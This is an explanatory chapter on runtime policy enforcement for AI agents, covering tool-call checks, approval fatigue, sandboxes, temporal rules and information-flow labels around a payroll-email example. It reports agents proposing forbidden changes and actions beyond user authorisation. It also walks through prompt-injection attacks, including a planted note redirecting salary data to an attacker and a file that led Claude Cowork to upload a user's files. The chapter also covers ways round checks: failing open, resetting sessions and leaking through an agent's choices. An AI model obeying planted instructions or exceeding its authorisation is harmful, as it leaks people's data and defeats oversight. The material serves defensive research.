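Many business tools check that a call is well formed but not that company policy allows it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the consequences in 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The cancellation tool, for example, confirms that a booking exists and then cancels it, even if the airline's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message. The agent could then tell the customer that the task had succeeded, and the log would not show that anything had gone wrong.

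Reddy and colleagues added four deterministic checks that read the booking database just before a tool changes it. If a check rejects the change, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. To measure precision, they counted a block as correct if the reference solution for the task also avoided that change.

| Check | What it blocks | Times it fired | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
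| Cancellation | Cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flight status rules out | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before write | Changes to a record the agent has not read in this session | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Wrongly priced or wrongly removed bags | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

With the checks, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a replication with new random seeds and three times as many runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five attempts with the checks, compared with 8% without them. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check fired. On the other 24, the difference could have been chance. Blocking forbidden changes improved success because those changes had been making runs fail.

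The cancellation check was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage check was just as deterministic, but it blocked 40 legitimate updates, so a company should measure the precision of each check separately. Even a correct block doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a permitted solution. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

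The cancellation check was especially useful in a task where the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the checks handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. The check reads the booking record, so the customer's false claims don't affect its result.

The checks also helped GPT-5.2, a much stronger model that newer ones have since overtaken. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, and the checks fired in 43 of 250 runs, so it was still proposing forbidden changes. This evidence is weaker because Reddy and colleagues did not replicate the test and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks in which the checks fired.

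The checks added little where the tools already had their own safeguards. In a simulated shop whose tools return an error for a forbidden change, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the checks, largely because a faulty check blocked corrected retries. On a general benchmark of function calling, a similar check was never triggered in 200 cases. Dana's company should find out what each tool already enforces before it adds a check. Its payroll database may reject queries about other departments, while its mail server probably accepts any address.

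The checks have shown a benefit only in the airline setting. Reddy and colleagues also tested them on the same tasks throughout, and did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well.

When one of their checks crashed, the call went ahead. They chose this behavior, called failing open, so that bugs in the checks wouldn't block legitimate work. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) recommends failing closed, which means refusing the call, for actions that delete, send or publish something. Dana's email is such an action. If its check failed open, an attacker who found an address that crashed the check could use that address to bypass it. The check on a search of the staff handbook could reasonably fail open.

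### Using a model's probability as a threshold

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a "decision gate" for rules that depend partly on the conversation. Before the session, a language model turns the written policy into code checks and yes/no questions. During the session, the code checks the recorded facts, and a separate model, Kev, reads the conversation and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. The gate counts a required "yes" as missing only if Kev gives it a probability of 5% or less.

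This threshold favours letting calls through. If Kev gave a 20% probability that Dana had asked for a particular recipient, the email would still go out. For an email containing salary data, a company could instead require a probability of at least 95%. The company would then have to measure how many legitimate emails this blocks, because a model's stated probabilities may not match how often it is right.

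With GPT-4.1 as the agent, one run of each airline task gave the following results.

| Checks before each change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, whatever it was | 50.0% |
| Questions to Kev only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |

Most of the gain came from code, which supports Reddy and colleagues' approach. For GPT-4.1, the improvement was also larger than a second chance alone would explain. But with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, sending changes back at random helped as much as the full gate. In a separate sample, 42 of 101 incorrect calls passed every question, because the questions covered the airline's policy but not what the user had asked for.

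After two rejections, the gate lets the agent's next proposal through without checking it. This prevents endless loops and may be acceptable for a system meant to improve an agent's performance. But it breaks Anderson's requirement that the check always run, so an agent that persists will succeed on its third attempt. A company could use the same questions but refuse the call or ask a person after two rejections.

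### Triggers, conditions and responses

A check can do more than allow or refuse a call. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. In this language, Dana's company might write:

```
rule @inspect_salary_email
trigger
  SendEmail
check
  contains_salary_data
  !has_standing_approval
enforce
  user_inspection
end
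```

The exclamation mark means "not", so this rule pauses any email that contains salary data and has no standing approval, for the user to approve or reject. Other responses stop the agent, make the model reconsider, or run a predefined action, such as replacing a query for individual salaries with one for totals. With Cedar, the gateway has to supply such responses.

AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule matches, so a call that no rule covers goes ahead, whereas AgentCore would refuse it by default. AgentSpec also runs inside the agent's own software, so it is vulnerable to tampering in the same way as Microsoft's middleware.

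In Wang and colleagues' tests, hand-written rules caught more than 90% of a coding agent's risky programs and added only milliseconds of delay. With a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the risk descriptions in the test sets, so they would probably catch fewer unfamiliar risks. In the coding test, the researchers also played the user who inspects flagged programs. They examined the code carefully, probably more so than a busy employee would, and let 58 of 333 programs through as harmless.

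### How well people review requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest study of this problem, a test of Claude Code. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. They refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

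Anthropic used the results to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. It missed 17% in an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

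Reviewers of AI-written code show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that, among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% became more likely to approve. They also scrutinised the code less.

Sending people fewer approval requests may not be enough to improve protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Another group first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions.

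The second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the requests came, they approved 66.8% of the excess actions, compared with 40.3% in the first group. The study can't establish why, partly because people saw a request only if they had chosen "ask", and partly because Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment ended. But the results show that an "ask" rule postpones the decision to a moment when people may decide badly.

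The company should therefore settle as many cases as possible in advance, as it does with the standing approval for the auditor's totals. The engine should refer a call to a person only when the rules don't decide it, a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and the person knows enough to judge. A call involving a new contact at the audit firm might meet all three conditions, in which case it should go to someone with authority over payroll data, not to Dana.

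### Making an approval request specific

People can't judge an approval request that doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that uninformative approval requests were a contributing factor in 31. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises everything in the script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in real products show only a raw command on one line.

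Users seem to pay more attention when they have something meaningful to review. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. The gateway must still check each call under an approved plan, because the agent may depart from it.

For an email that falls outside the standing approval, the payroll manager might see this request:

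```
Approve one email?

To:        accounts@auditor.example
           (appointed auditor, contract ends 31 March)
Contains:  Salary totals for 3 engineering teams
           (the smallest has 6 people)
Source:    Restricted payroll records
For:       Dana, payroll analyst
Reason:    Standing approval covers groups of 10 or more
Undo:      Not possible after sending
```

Ordinary software should fill in these fields from the proposed call and the company's records. If the model wrote the description, a planted instruction could make it describe a harmful email as routine. For a similar reason, Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations of its actions. The line on whether the action can be undone follows a recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?*.

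The approval should cover only this text and this recipient, and expire after a short time. If the model changes a figure afterwards, the gateway should request approval again. To limit fatigue, *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and auditing anyone who approves many requests in a row. A company could also include an occasional test request that the reviewer should refuse, as Anthropic did in its study.

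### Narrow tools, general tools and sandboxes

A gateway can judge a call only if the arguments show what the call will do. A narrow tool such as "get_salary_totals" might accept only a department and a quarter, and a rule can check both. A general tool that runs shell commands or Python code accepts a whole program as its argument. The command "python3 report.py" contains nothing suspicious, but the script could read and upload every payroll file.

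*Sandlock* (2026) argues that no list of permitted commands can solve this problem, because nobody can foresee every command a model will write or every address a program will contact. A rule that permits all Python commands permits almost anything, so Claude Code suspends such rules in its automatic approval mode and the classifier checks these commands too.

General tools also need a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can reach. Claude Code's sandbox lets programs read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks the network by default. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox meant people no longer had to judge every command, which reduced approval requests by 84%. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compared the source code of eleven coding agents, found a substantial sandbox in OpenAI's Codex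 and an optional one in Claude Code, while OpenCode relied on permission rules alone.

Office workers usually can't judge shell commands, so Anthropic's Cowork assistant runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has chosen. But Cowork also had to be able to contact Anthropic's servers, and one attack used that connection to get data out. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key for those servers. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The network check allowed the upload because it tested only the destination address, so permission to contact the servers was permission to use everything they offered. Anthropic now blocks requests to its servers that don't carry the session's own credentials.

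Rules can also be enforced inside the operating system. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) checks what a script and the programs it starts do, so a rule against saving code changes before the tests have passed still applies when a script tries to save them. An ordinary sandbox returns only an error code, whereas ActPlane also gives the agent the rule it broke and a way to comply. In a benchmark, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives, which included checks on tool calls, and it slowed agents by 1.9%. It can still miss a program that does the same thing as a forbidden command under another name.

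Dana's assistant is safest with no general tool, since her request needs only a payroll query and an email. If she also wanted a chart, the company could run the Python code in a sandbox that has no network access and contains only the totals. The chart could then leave the company only through the email tool, where the gateway would check it.

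## How does the engine follow data through many steps?

An engine that judges each call separately can approve every step of a leak. Suppose Dana's company lets payroll staff email suppliers and other outside contacts. The engine lets her assistant query the engineering salaries, because she may read them, and also lets it email an outside address. If the model follows the planted instruction and sends the records to the planted address, each call is allowed and only the sequence is wrong. The check for named figures may catch the message, but it is partly a classifier, so it will miss some wordings.

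Cedar can't express a rule about a sequence of calls, because each decision depends only on the current request and stored facts. The engine can follow a whole session by keeping a record of earlier calls, or by labeling the data and tracking where the labels go.

### Rules about earlier calls

In August 2026, AWS introduced temporal policies for AgentCore. The conditions in these policies refer to earlier calls in the same session. Companies write the policies in Dogwood, an open-source language that accepts every Cedar rule and adds conditions marked "when temporal". AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists the events these conditions can match. The gateway records a request when the engine allows a call, a response when the tool succeeds, and an error when the engine denies the call or the tool fails.

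Dana's company could write these three rules (with shortened names):

```
// Order rule: no general email after a payroll query
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    Action::"query_payroll"::request{ eventResource: resource }
};

// Amount rule: at most 200 salary records per session
forbid (principal, action == Action::"query_payroll", resource)
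when temporal {
  exists (total: Long). (
    sum n for (n: Long), (t: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 24h (
        Action::"query_payroll"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.maxRows: n } && tp(t)))
  ) == total && total > 200
};

// Approval rule: one approval for each email to the auditor
permit (principal, action == Action::"email_auditor", resource)
when temporal {
  !Action::"email_auditor"::response{ eventResource: resource }
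  since within 1h
  Action::"approve_email"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.body: context.input.body,
    output.approved: true }
};
```

The order rule blocks general email once the assistant has queried individual salaries. The "email_auditor" tool still works, because it can send only to the address in the contracts register. The amount rule adds up the rows requested in the session, including those in the current query, and blocks any query that would take the total above 200.

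The approval rule permits an email to the auditor if the payroll manager approved exactly that text within the last hour and no email has gone to the auditor since that approval. It must replace any earlier rule that permits this email, because a single applicable permit is enough for an Allow. The "approve_email" tool must get its answer from the manager, not from the model.

Agents often make several calls at once, which can cause a rule that looks correct to fail. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up responses finds none yet and allows all three, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. The approval rule has to match responses, because otherwise the pending email would cancel its own approval. Two emails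 proposed at the same moment could therefore share one approval, so the agent's software should wait for each email to finish before proposing the next.

Other mistakes are easy to make. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) includes a rule meant to cap an agent's trades at $60,000 per session, but the published code adds up a field from requests to the price-lookup tool, not the trading tool. Companies have fewer ways to find such errors because Cedar's analysis tools don't support temporal conditions, as InfoQ notes. They can still replay old sessions. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an AWS service, still in preview, that shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would block.

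The history covers only one session, and the software that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a caller can therefore reset a limit by starting a new session. The model should have no control over the identifier, and a limit that must hold across sessions should be enforced in the payroll database.

Rules about earlier calls are imprecise even when they work. After one payroll query, the order rule stops Dana's assistant from emailing a supplier about printer paper. It also covers only the tool it names, so it would miss salaries that the assistant read from a spreadsheet or from notes saved in an earlier session. A more precise rule would depend on the data in the email.

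### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data and applies those labels to anything a program derives from it. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* in 1976. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain how recent agent systems apply it with two kinds of label. A confidentiality label records who may read the data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted. Data is untrusted if an outsider could have written or changed it.

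The company's four sensitivity labels are ranked from Public to Restricted, so one of any two is always stricter. Sets of permitted readers are more precise, and removing readers makes a set stricter, but some sets can't be ranked against each other. For example, if payroll staff and the auditor may read one file, and payroll staff and Sam may read another, neither set is stricter because neither contains the other.

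Data derived from both files needs a label at least as strict as each of theirs. The least strict label that meets this condition is called the join, written ⊔, and any two labels in a lattice have one. For sets of readers, the join is the people who appear in both sets:

```
{payroll staff, auditor} ⊔ {payroll staff, Sam} = {payroll staff}
trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
```

Software can't tell which parts of its input a language model used for a given sentence. The engine therefore keeps a context label, which is the join of the labels on everything the model has read so far in the session. Anything the model writes gets this label. The engine then applies two standard rules before a tool runs:

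- The recipients rule allows a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data. It resembles the participants rule for choosing documents, but it applies to what the model has actually read.
- The trusted-context rule allows a consequential call, such as a payment or an email, only if the context was still trusted when the model decided to make it.

Kolluri and colleagues require calls that send data to pass only one of the two rules. Their aim is to stop prompt injection, and in a trusted context no planted text can have influenced the decision. Requiring only one rule is too lenient for payroll data, because models also leak data when nobody is attacking them, so Dana's company should require both.

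The table shows the context label throughout her session. The planted instruction is in a note on the engineering pay review, which any employee can read and edit.

| Step | Label of the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dana makes her request | Anyone, trusted | Anyone, trusted |
| The assistant reads the approved table of totals | Payroll staff and auditor, trusted | Payroll staff and auditor, trusted |
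| The assistant reads the individual salary records | Engineering payroll analysts, trusted | Engineering payroll analysts, trusted |
| The assistant reads the pay review note | All employees, untrusted | Engineering payroll analysts, untrusted |
| The model proposes an email to the planted address | None | The engine blocks the call |

The email breaks both rules. The owner of the planted address isn't an engineering payroll analyst, and the model made its decision after reading untrusted text. The engine didn't have to recognise the instruction or examine the email's wording, so a cleverer instruction would have made no difference.

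### When one item restricts everything after it

The same labels also block the email that Dana wanted. Both rules would have allowed it if the assistant had written to the auditor right after reading the totals. Once the assistant has read the salary records, the recipients rule blocks any email to the auditor, even one that contains only totals. The note then makes the context untrusted, so the trusted-context rule blocks every consequential call for the rest of the session.

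The main practical difficulty with information-flow control is that a context label can only become stricter. Kolluri and colleagues report that such defences have reduced the share of completed tasks by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The simplest remedy is for the assistant to read less, which is another reason to prepare the auditor's summary in a separate session from Dana's. Other remedies let the assistant use a file without putting its contents in the main model's context.

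### Hidden variables and an isolated model

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that hides tool results from the main model. If a result would make the context label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and ordinary software substitutes the contents just before the tool runs. In this way, an assistant could file the pay review note in the right folder without the model reading it.

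When the model needs information from a hidden file, FIDES can query a second, isolated model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. In Dana's case, the query might be whether the note covers last quarter, with "yes" and "no" as the only possible answers. The planted instruction could make the answer wrong, but it couldn't add an email address to it. Company rules can let such a narrow answer enter the context without changing the context's label. A free-text answer could carry the planted instruction into the context, so the fixed format provides much of the protection.

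Simon Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. It works best for tasks that Costa and colleagues call data-independent, in which the same sequence of calls is right whatever the data contains. Emailing a fixed table of totals to the auditor is data-independent, but "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not, because the right calls depend on the list. When the calls depend on the data, the FIDES model can open a variable and read it in full, but the context then takes on the variable's label.

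With its rules enforced, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Without enforcement, attacks succeeded against every design, including FIDES, so hiding data is not enough by itself. Hiding data also caused FIDES to complete 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent when enforcement was off.

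CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, is stricter. Its main model writes the whole plan as a short program before any data arrives. For Dana, the program might be:

```
totals = get_salary_totals("engineering", "last quarter")
draft  = isolated_model("Summarise these totals", totals)
email_auditor(draft)
```

Text in the data can affect the draft, but it can't add a line to the program. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks this before every tool call. A call to a general email tool could therefore fail if the address came from an untrusted file. The drawback, according to Kolluri and colleagues, is that the plan can't depend on tool results, so CaMeL can't work through a to-do list it hasn't read.

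CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove where information goes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which studies CaMeL's use in companies, also recommends using a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions instead.

### Planning around the labels

The model in FIDES isn't given the rules, so it sometimes opens a variable unnecessarily and loses permission to act. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES that adds the current context label and the rule for each tool to the model's instructions. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why the contents are needed and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards.

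PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a variable's contents, which changes the label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. If the model needs to read the email but won't take any consequential action afterwards, it can open the variable without asking anyone.

The researchers measured how many approvals each design needed on AgentDojo. The basic agent asked for approval before every consequential call, and the others asked only when a call broke a rule. The results are averages over five runs with o3-mini, a small, older model that newer ones outperform.

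| Design | Approvals across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

Labels alone removed a third of the approvals, with no loss of completed tasks. PRUDENTIA had a larger advantage over FIDES with o4-mini, needing 19.2 approvals against 36.8, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

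On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, planted text diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. It never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. But the only legitimate tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which the agent could do without reading untrusted text.

These tests assume that people approve legitimate calls and stop malicious ones, but Anthropic's study of approval requests gives little reason to expect that. Human error makes it more valuable to reduce requests, but it also makes endorsement risky. If Dana skims the pay review note and endorses it, the planted instruction becomes trusted text, and the trusted-context rule no longer protects her.

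Declassification means relaxing a confidentiality label. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of PRUDENTIA because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so they prefer that people approve individual calls. The standing approval for the auditor's totals avoids much of this problem because it declassifies only the output of one fixed query for a named recipient, while the salary records keep their label.

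### Following data through a program

The designs so far assume that the engine knows what each tool does with its data. A command that runs a script gives no such information. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, a project from Google and two universities, find out what a command does by running it where its effects can still be undone:

1. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, so the real files stay unchanged. A proxy holds any outgoing network request.
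2. It records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open, read or write something.
3. It translates these into simple actions, such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file to that site", and updates the label of each file.
4. It checks the actions against the rules. If all of them pass, it applies the changes to the real files and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards everything.

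In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, then copies a sensitive inventory into the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second because the report now has the inventory's label. The label would also survive a chain of temporary files. A rule about earlier calls could follow such a chain only for a fixed number of steps, according to Sistla and colleagues. Copying data between files also doesn't make the context label stricter, because the data doesn't enter the model's context.

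System calls don't show which bytes a program used. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. This prevents missed flows but causes some false positives.

The researchers replayed recorded coding-agent sessions, some harmless and some containing an attack, from two benchmarks. For comparison, they tested Claude Code's automatic approval classifier, running on Claude Sonnet 5.

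| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless sessions blocked, first benchmark | Harmless sessions blocked, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Classifier with default rules | 91.6% | 35.3% | 5.7% |
| Classifier given Tether's rules | 89.2% | 14.7% | 1.7% |

Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't mentioned, and seven involved contact with undeclared sites. A company might want to know about both kinds anyway. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents.

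The perfect score applies only to sessions in which Tether could trace every action. Among the other sessions that the researchers could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required a judgement about the meaning of content, which no monitor of data flows can make. A further 36.3% and 71.5% used databases or programs that kept running in the background. Tether can block these or refer them to a person, but can't yet follow data through them.

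The test also favoured Tether because Sistla and colleagues had refined the rules by running them on benchmark sessions, so a company's first set of rules would probably do worse. They proved in Lean that the finished rules guarantee seven properties, one of which is that secret data never leaves the machine. The proofs take the translated actions as given, so they don't cover errors in the tracing. In a test with only ten tasks, an AI agent set to attack the system succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after the researchers had fixed the gaps it exposed.

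Tether suits agents that write and run code. It would add little for Dana's assistant, which has no general tool and gets its salary data from a database.

### Several agents

A company may divide Dana's request between a research agent that reads the payroll data and a writing agent that drafts the email. The writing agent never opens a salary record, so a context label based only on the files it opens would be too lenient. The research agent's message therefore has to include that agent's context label.

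Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which builds a graph of all messages, tool calls and results across the agents. An arrow connects two events if the earlier one may have influenced the later one. The rules, written in Datalog, follow the arrows back as far as they go:

```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).

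Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". An event has a secret if it is a sensitive input or depends on another event that has a secret. The last line denies an outside message that depends on both secret and untrusted data. If the research agent reads the salaries and the pay review note, then sends a summary to the writing agent, FORGE denies the resulting email to the planted address. Dana's company should remove "Tainted(a)" for Restricted data, because otherwise a model that had read nothing untrusted could email the salaries by mistake. The company would then need an exception for the approved totals.

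On AgentDojo, FORGE was about as secure as information-flow control and completed substantially more tasks. This result depends on a complete graph. If two agents exchange data through a shared folder that the monitor doesn't cover, both the arrow and the label are missing. AgentCore's temporal policies have a similar limit, as they follow a request from agent to agent only within one AWS account and region. According to AWS, any other software between the agents must pass on the token that links the calls.

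### Leaks through the agent's choices

Labels follow data, but an agent's behaviour can also reveal a secret. Suppose the assistant checks whether an engineer earns more than £60,000 and emails a supplier only if the answer is no. The email doesn't mention the salary, but the supplier can learn something about it from whether the email arrives. The context label helps if the model sends the email after reading the answer, because the email then carries the answer's label. If no email is sent, the label can't prevent the supplier from learning from its absence.

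Answers released from an isolated model carry a similar risk. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but 17 can identify any salary below £131,072 to the nearest pound, because each answer halves the remaining range and 2¹⁷ is 131,072.

Costa and colleagues accept this limit. Their guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers data that passes through the agent's calls, but not everything an observer could infer from the agent's choices. They argue that this is enough to stop most practical prompt injections. Sistla and colleagues explain that a monitor can't fully solve the problem while an agent is running, because it observes only one run, and proving that nothing leaks requires comparing all the runs that differ only in the secret.

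For payroll data, the remaining risk seems acceptable if the company limits the number of released answers, for example with a rule like the amount rule. An attacker emailing the whole file at once is a much greater danger, and labels prevent that.

### Who sets the labels

The guarantees also depend on the first label each piece of data receives. If a salary file has no sensitivity label, it can leave the company without breaking the recipients rule, and labeling methods make errors. Assigning integrity labels takes more work. In the Tether tests, the researchers used each task's description to set its labels and lists of permitted sites. They compare the problem to writing rules for SELinux, a Linux security system whose developers needed around five years to arrive at practical ones.

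A company can assign integrity labels by source, without reading the content. In the WASP tests, Kolluri and colleagues marked everything users had written on a website as untrusted, and the site's own buttons and menus as trusted. Dana's company could likewise trust its payroll database and distrust incoming mail, web pages and any folder that many people can edit. Data from an unknown source should start as untrusted and readable only by the user.

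When a company labels data by source, it may need to label some fields separately. If employees can type their own "preferred name" into the payroll system, that field may contain an instruction, so the company should mark it untrusted even though it trusts the salaries in the same system.

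## Can the rules be generated for each task?

Whether a tool call is appropriate often depends on what the user asked for. An assistant needs a payment tool to refund a customer but not to summarise an inbox. If a fixed rule allows payments, text planted in an email could trigger one while the assistant writes the summary. If the rule forbids them, the refund fails. A company can avoid this problem by using a separate assistant for each job, but a general assistant has to handle both requests.

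Zheng and colleagues examined 1,127 written rules that software could check by observing what an agent does. Only 26.4% were complete as written. Another 64.2% depended on facts about the project, such as which files make up "the test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task, with exceptions such as "unless explicitly requested". A person can look up the project facts once and put them in a fixed rule, so few rules seem to need rewriting for every task. The 9.4% figure probably understates that need, though, because people seldom write down what each possible request should allow.

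### Policies written before the agent reads anything

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed in *Contextual Agent Security* that a language model write a new policy for each request. Their Google project, Conseca, gives this model the request, the tool descriptions and any other context the developer trusts, such as the user's name and address book. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, a condition on its arguments and a reason that people can read. The agent starts work only after the model has written the policy, and ordinary code checks each of the agent's calls against it.

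In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email from Alice to company addresses with "urgent" in the subject, and forbids deleting anything. But the published condition searches for "@work.com" anywhere in the address, so it would also accept "eve@work.com.attacker.example". A reviewer could easily miss this, and a model that writes a new policy for every request has many chances to make such mistakes.

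More trusted context makes the policy more precise but gives attackers more ways to influence it. For example, Conseca's prototype treats file names as trusted context, so anyone who can add a file to a shared folder could influence the policy through the file's name.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the Conseca prototype on 20 email and file tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since surpassed. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under one that forbade all changes. The researchers also planted an email with a request to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to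 carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

### Why this is not circular

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that one model can write rules to restrict another without circularity because the two work under different conditions. The policy generator reads only the request and the tool descriptions, so text planted in a file can't reach it. It also does one short translation, while the agent works through many steps and may drift from its goal. The paper compares the generator to a program that works out from its command line which privileges it needs, then gives up the rest before reading data from the network. *ToolFence* (2026) isolates its rule-writing model in the same way.

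This defence assumes that the request comes from the user, that the tools work as documented and that every call passes through the check. The generator must also translate the request accurately, but it doesn't judge whether the user should have made it. If Dana asked for the board's pay, the generator would write a policy that allows the assistant to fetch it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Conseca for assuming that its policy generator is safe and for checking each call separately, which means it can miss a harmful sequence. Sapien, which Google researchers presented in October 2026, addresses the second weakness with policies that cover whole sequences of calls.

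### A Sapien policy for Dana's request

Sapien builds its policies from regular expressions, a notation that programmers normally use to describe patterns in text. Here the pattern describes the tool calls an agent may make:

```
a . b       a, and then b
a + b       either a or b
a*          a, any number of times
a || b      both, with their steps in any order
a@x         a, saving its arguments and result as x
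defer(g)    a part of the policy to be written later
```

For Dana's request, a simplified policy might be:

```
( get_salary_totals(department="engineering", quarter="last")@totals
  || find_auditor@auditor
  || read_file* )
. send_email(to=PREDICATE(is_auditor), cc="",
             body=PREDICATE(is_summary))

def is_auditor(address):
    return address == auditor.result

def is_summary(text):
    return verify_with_ai(
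        "Does this email only summarise these totals?",
        totals.result, text)
```

The assistant must fetch the totals and look up the auditor's address, in either order, and it may read files while doing so. It may then send one email. A predicate is a short function that checks an argument. The predicate "is_auditor" compares the proposed address with the earlier lookup result. Sapien doesn't restrict arguments that the policy leaves out, so the policy also requires the copy field to be empty.

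Suppose the assistant completes both lookups, reads the pay review note and proposes an email to the planted address. The engine refuses the call because this address differs from the saved one, and it returns the failed condition to the model. The assistant then proposes sending the totals to the auditor. The address matches, the copy field is empty and the judge answers yes, so the engine allows the email. This email completes the sequence, so the engine would refuse any further email, even to the auditor.

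To follow the session, Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them, and stores the current state along with the saved results. A call can sometimes match two parts of a policy. For example, if the policy includes one inbox search for an invoice and another for a question from Bob, the first search the engine sees might match either. The engine keeps both possibilities until a later call rules one out.

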